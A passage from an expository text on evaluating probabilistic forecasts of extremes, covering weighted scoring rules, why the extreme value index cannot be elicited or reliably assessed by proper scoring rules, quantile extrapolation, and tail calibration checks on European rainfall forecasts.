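The overall difference is not significant, but both of the others are.

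For forecasts of whole distributions, Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, show how to build similar scores from two parts. One part evaluates the probability that the forecaster gave to the region. The other applies only if the outcome lands in the region, and evaluates the shape of the forecast there. In the logarithmic version, the score is $-\log f(y)$ if the outcome is in the region and $-\log(1-P)$ if it is not, where $f$ is the forecast density and $P$ is the forecast probability of the region. Without the $-\log(1-P)$ term, forecasters could improve their scores by exaggerating $P$.

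Lerch and colleagues doubt that such weighting makes real differences easier to detect. When one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score is close to the best possible. In their simulations, weighted scores generally did no better. Holzmann and Klar reply that the purpose of weighting is to ignore faults outside the region of interest. A forecast that is poor in the centre but right in the tail should win if only the tail matters, and the simulations could not show this because the competing forecasts had no faults outside the region. This is a good reason to use a weighted score when the user is indifferent to the rest of the distribution, but weighting doesn't increase the number of extreme outcomes, so the shortage of data remains.

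### The extreme value index

A longer record would eventually separate the forecasts of 2.33 and 1.96. For some other properties of the tail, no length of record is enough. The most important is the extreme value index, which describes how quickly the tail thins out. Take the largest of $n$ independent outcomes, and shift and rescale it suitably as $n$ grows. For most standard distributions, the probability that the result is at most $x$ approaches

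$$\exp\!\left\{-(1+\gamma x)^{-1/\gamma}\right\},$$

and the number $\gamma$ is the index. (For $\gamma=0$ the limit is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.) The normal distribution has an index of 0, and a negative index means that outcomes have an upper limit. If $\gamma$ is positive, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-1/\gamma}$. Doubling a high threshold then makes exceedances 16 times rarer if $\gamma=1/4$ but only 4 times rarer if $\gamma=1/2$.

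Let $G$ be a distribution with $P(Y>x)=x^{-4}$ for $x\ge 1$, and let $H$ be one with $P(Y>x)=x^{-2}$ over the same range. Their extreme value indices are 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose we mix them, giving $H$ a weight of one in a million.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it under $G$ | Under the mixture, relative to $G$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 10 thousand | 1.0001 times |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1.01 times |
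| 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 2 times |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 thousand trillion | 101 times |

Far enough out, $H$ always takes over, so the mixture has an index of 1/2 however small the weight on $H$. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, call a functional $T$ with this behaviour a max-functional:

$$T\big((1-\lambda)G+\lambda H\big)=\max\big(T(G),T(H)\big)\quad\text{for } 0<\lambda<1.$$

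The extreme value index is a max-functional for heavy-tailed distributions, those with a positive index. Another example is the upper endpoint, the largest value an outcome can take. Max-functionals pass the mixture test because if two distributions have the same value of the functional, every mixture of them has that value too. But no max-functional is elicitable unless it is constant.

The argument is similar to the one for the smallest 0.75-quantile of spare-part sales. Suppose some score $S$ were strictly consistent for the index. Let $D(F)$ be the expected score of the forecast 1/4 minus the expected score of the forecast 1/2 when outcomes follow $F$.

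1. Under $G$, the forecast 1/4 is correct, so $D(G)$ is negative.
2. Under a mixture that gives $H$ any positive weight $\lambda$, the forecast 1/2 is correct, so $D$ is positive.
3. $D$ under the mixture equals $(1-\lambda)D(G)+\lambda D(H)$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, this approaches $D(G)$.

Positive numbers cannot approach a negative one, so no such score exists.

Expected Shortfall has a strictly consistent score if forecasters also report Value at Risk, but additional reports don't give the index one. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that its elicitation complexity is infinite if each additional number must be elicitable and change continuously as distributions are mixed. Suppose the index could be calculated from several such numbers, and take two distributions that differ in only one of them. Their mixtures take every value of that number in between, while the index stays fixed at the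 larger of its two values. The index therefore can't depend on that number in that range or, by the same argument, on any of the others. The tail measures that Fissler and colleagues studied avoid this problem because they start from a fixed quantile, whereas the index depends only on what happens beyond every quantile.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Ranking full predictive distributions with a proper scoring rule, and taking the index from the best one, does not reliably solve the problem. A strictly proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but Brehmer and Strokorb prove that a forecast with the wrong index can have an expected score arbitrarily close to it.

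Write $\bar S(P,Q)$ for the expected score of forecast $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$, and $G_\lambda$ for the mixture that gives $H$ weight $\lambda$. If outcomes follow $G_\lambda$, reporting $G_\lambda$ is at least as good as reporting $G$. If they follow $H$, reporting $H$ is at least as good as reporting $G_\lambda$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$\bar S(G_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[\bar S(G,H)-\bar S(H,H)\big].$$

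The right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ shrinks, but the index of $G_\lambda$ remains 1/2. Under the CRPS, the excess expected score is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions. For the one-in-a-million mixture, it is less than $10^{-13}$, compared with an expected score of 0.19 for the true distribution.

Emphasising the tail does not help, because region-weighted scoring rules are also proper and the theorem covers all proper rules. Using many rules at once doesn't help either. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, consider a collection of proper rules. When the true distribution is $G$, at least one rule in the collection shows a gap of some fixed size for every forecast with a heavier tail than $G$. They prove that when $G$ is instead the forecast and the truth has a heavier tail, the largest penalty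 in the collection is infinite. The collection could show whether a forecast's tail is too light, but not which of two such forecasts is better.

Modellers have begun to mention the result when they report scores. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates predictive distributions from general-purpose models for tabular data, lists it among the limitations, along with the fact that rare events require large samples.

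The theorem matters less to someone who needs a particular quantile. In the example, the mixture and $G$ have practically the same 99.9% quantile, and even exceeding 100 is only 1% more likely under the mixture. No method, whether or not it uses scores, could reliably tell the two distributions apart from a few thousand observations, because on average only one in a million draws from the mixture comes from $H$.

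### Extrapolating from less extreme quantiles

Brehmer and Strokorb note that the index is often a means to an end, which is to extrapolate from the data to a high quantile or to Expected Shortfall. The usual formula starts from a threshold $u$ that outcomes exceed with a known probability $\zeta$, and estimates the $p$-quantile as

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right],$$

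where $\sigma$ measures the typical size of the excess over $u$. If outcomes exceed $u$ 1% of the time and the target is the 99.99% quantile, the estimate is $u+4.6\sigma$ for an index of 0, $u+8.6\sigma$ for 1/4 and $u+18\sigma$ for 1/2. A small error in the index can therefore matter a great deal.

Gandy and colleagues test such extrapolations on an easier target that is equally extreme relative to the data used to predict it. In their record of 7,500 observations, the original target has an expected 0.5 exceedances. The evaluator could split the record into 11 blocks of about 682 observations, and each method would use one block to predict the level that outcomes exceed once in 1,364 observations. That level also has an expected 0.5 exceedances in the block, but about five in the rest of the record, so the pinball loss can be computed on data that probably include exceedances. The evaluator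 repeats this for each block and averages the scores.

In simulations, this approach selected better predictors than scoring the original target directly, provided that the extrapolation formula fitted reasonably well in different parts of the data. It assumes that a method that extrapolates well from 682 observations will also do so from 7,500. A change in the tail beyond the range of the data, as in the mixture of $G$ and $H$, would break that assumption without affecting the scores.

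### Checking tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking whether a forecaster's probabilities for extreme outcomes are reliable. For a high threshold $t$, they make two comparisons.

- **Occurrence:** the number of outcomes above $t$, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding $t$, should be close to 1.
- **Severity:** for each outcome $y$ above $t$, the evaluator calculates $(F(y)-F(t))/(1-F(t))$, where $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

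Suppose a forecast gives a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 0.5% chance of more than 18 mm, and 18 mm falls. The severity value is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If far more than a quarter of the severity values are above 0.75, the forecast tails are too light. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as the threshold $t$ approaches the upper endpoint. A forecast can pass ordinary calibration checks overall and still be unreliable in the tail.

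They applied these checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 European stations. Two statistical methods corrected the output of a physics-based model. One assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, the family that appears in the limit defining the index. The logistic method had the better average CRPS, by about 1%, but the p-values from the tail checks favoured the GEV method.

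| Check | Logistic | GEV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence above 10 mm | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Severity above 10 mm | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Occurrence above 15 mm | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Severity above 15 mm | 0.00 | 0.83 |

An evaluator who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen the method with unreliable forecasts of heavy rain. The GEV forecasts did not pass every test at the 5% level either. But the tests assume independent cases, and nearby stations often get rain from the same storm, so the p-values are probably too small.

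The definition concerns a limit, but the data stop at a finite threshold. About 0.5% of the rainfall measurements (some 400 cases) exceed 15 mm. Applying the result to a once-in-a-century storm assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond that point.

Tail calibration is also a weak basis for ranking forecasts. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is tail calibrated while knowing nothing about tomorrow's weather. Allen and colleagues suggest preferring the forecast that remains tail calibrated when the evaluator uses more information, for example by checking days with different weather patterns separately. This criterion cannot rank two forecasts that both fail the check, or two that pass it for different kinds of information.

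A modeller can also use the check during training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a measure of tail miscalibration, multiplied by a constant, to the average score that the model minimises. The modeller has to choose the constant, and so decide how much average accuracy to give up for more reliable warnings of extremes.
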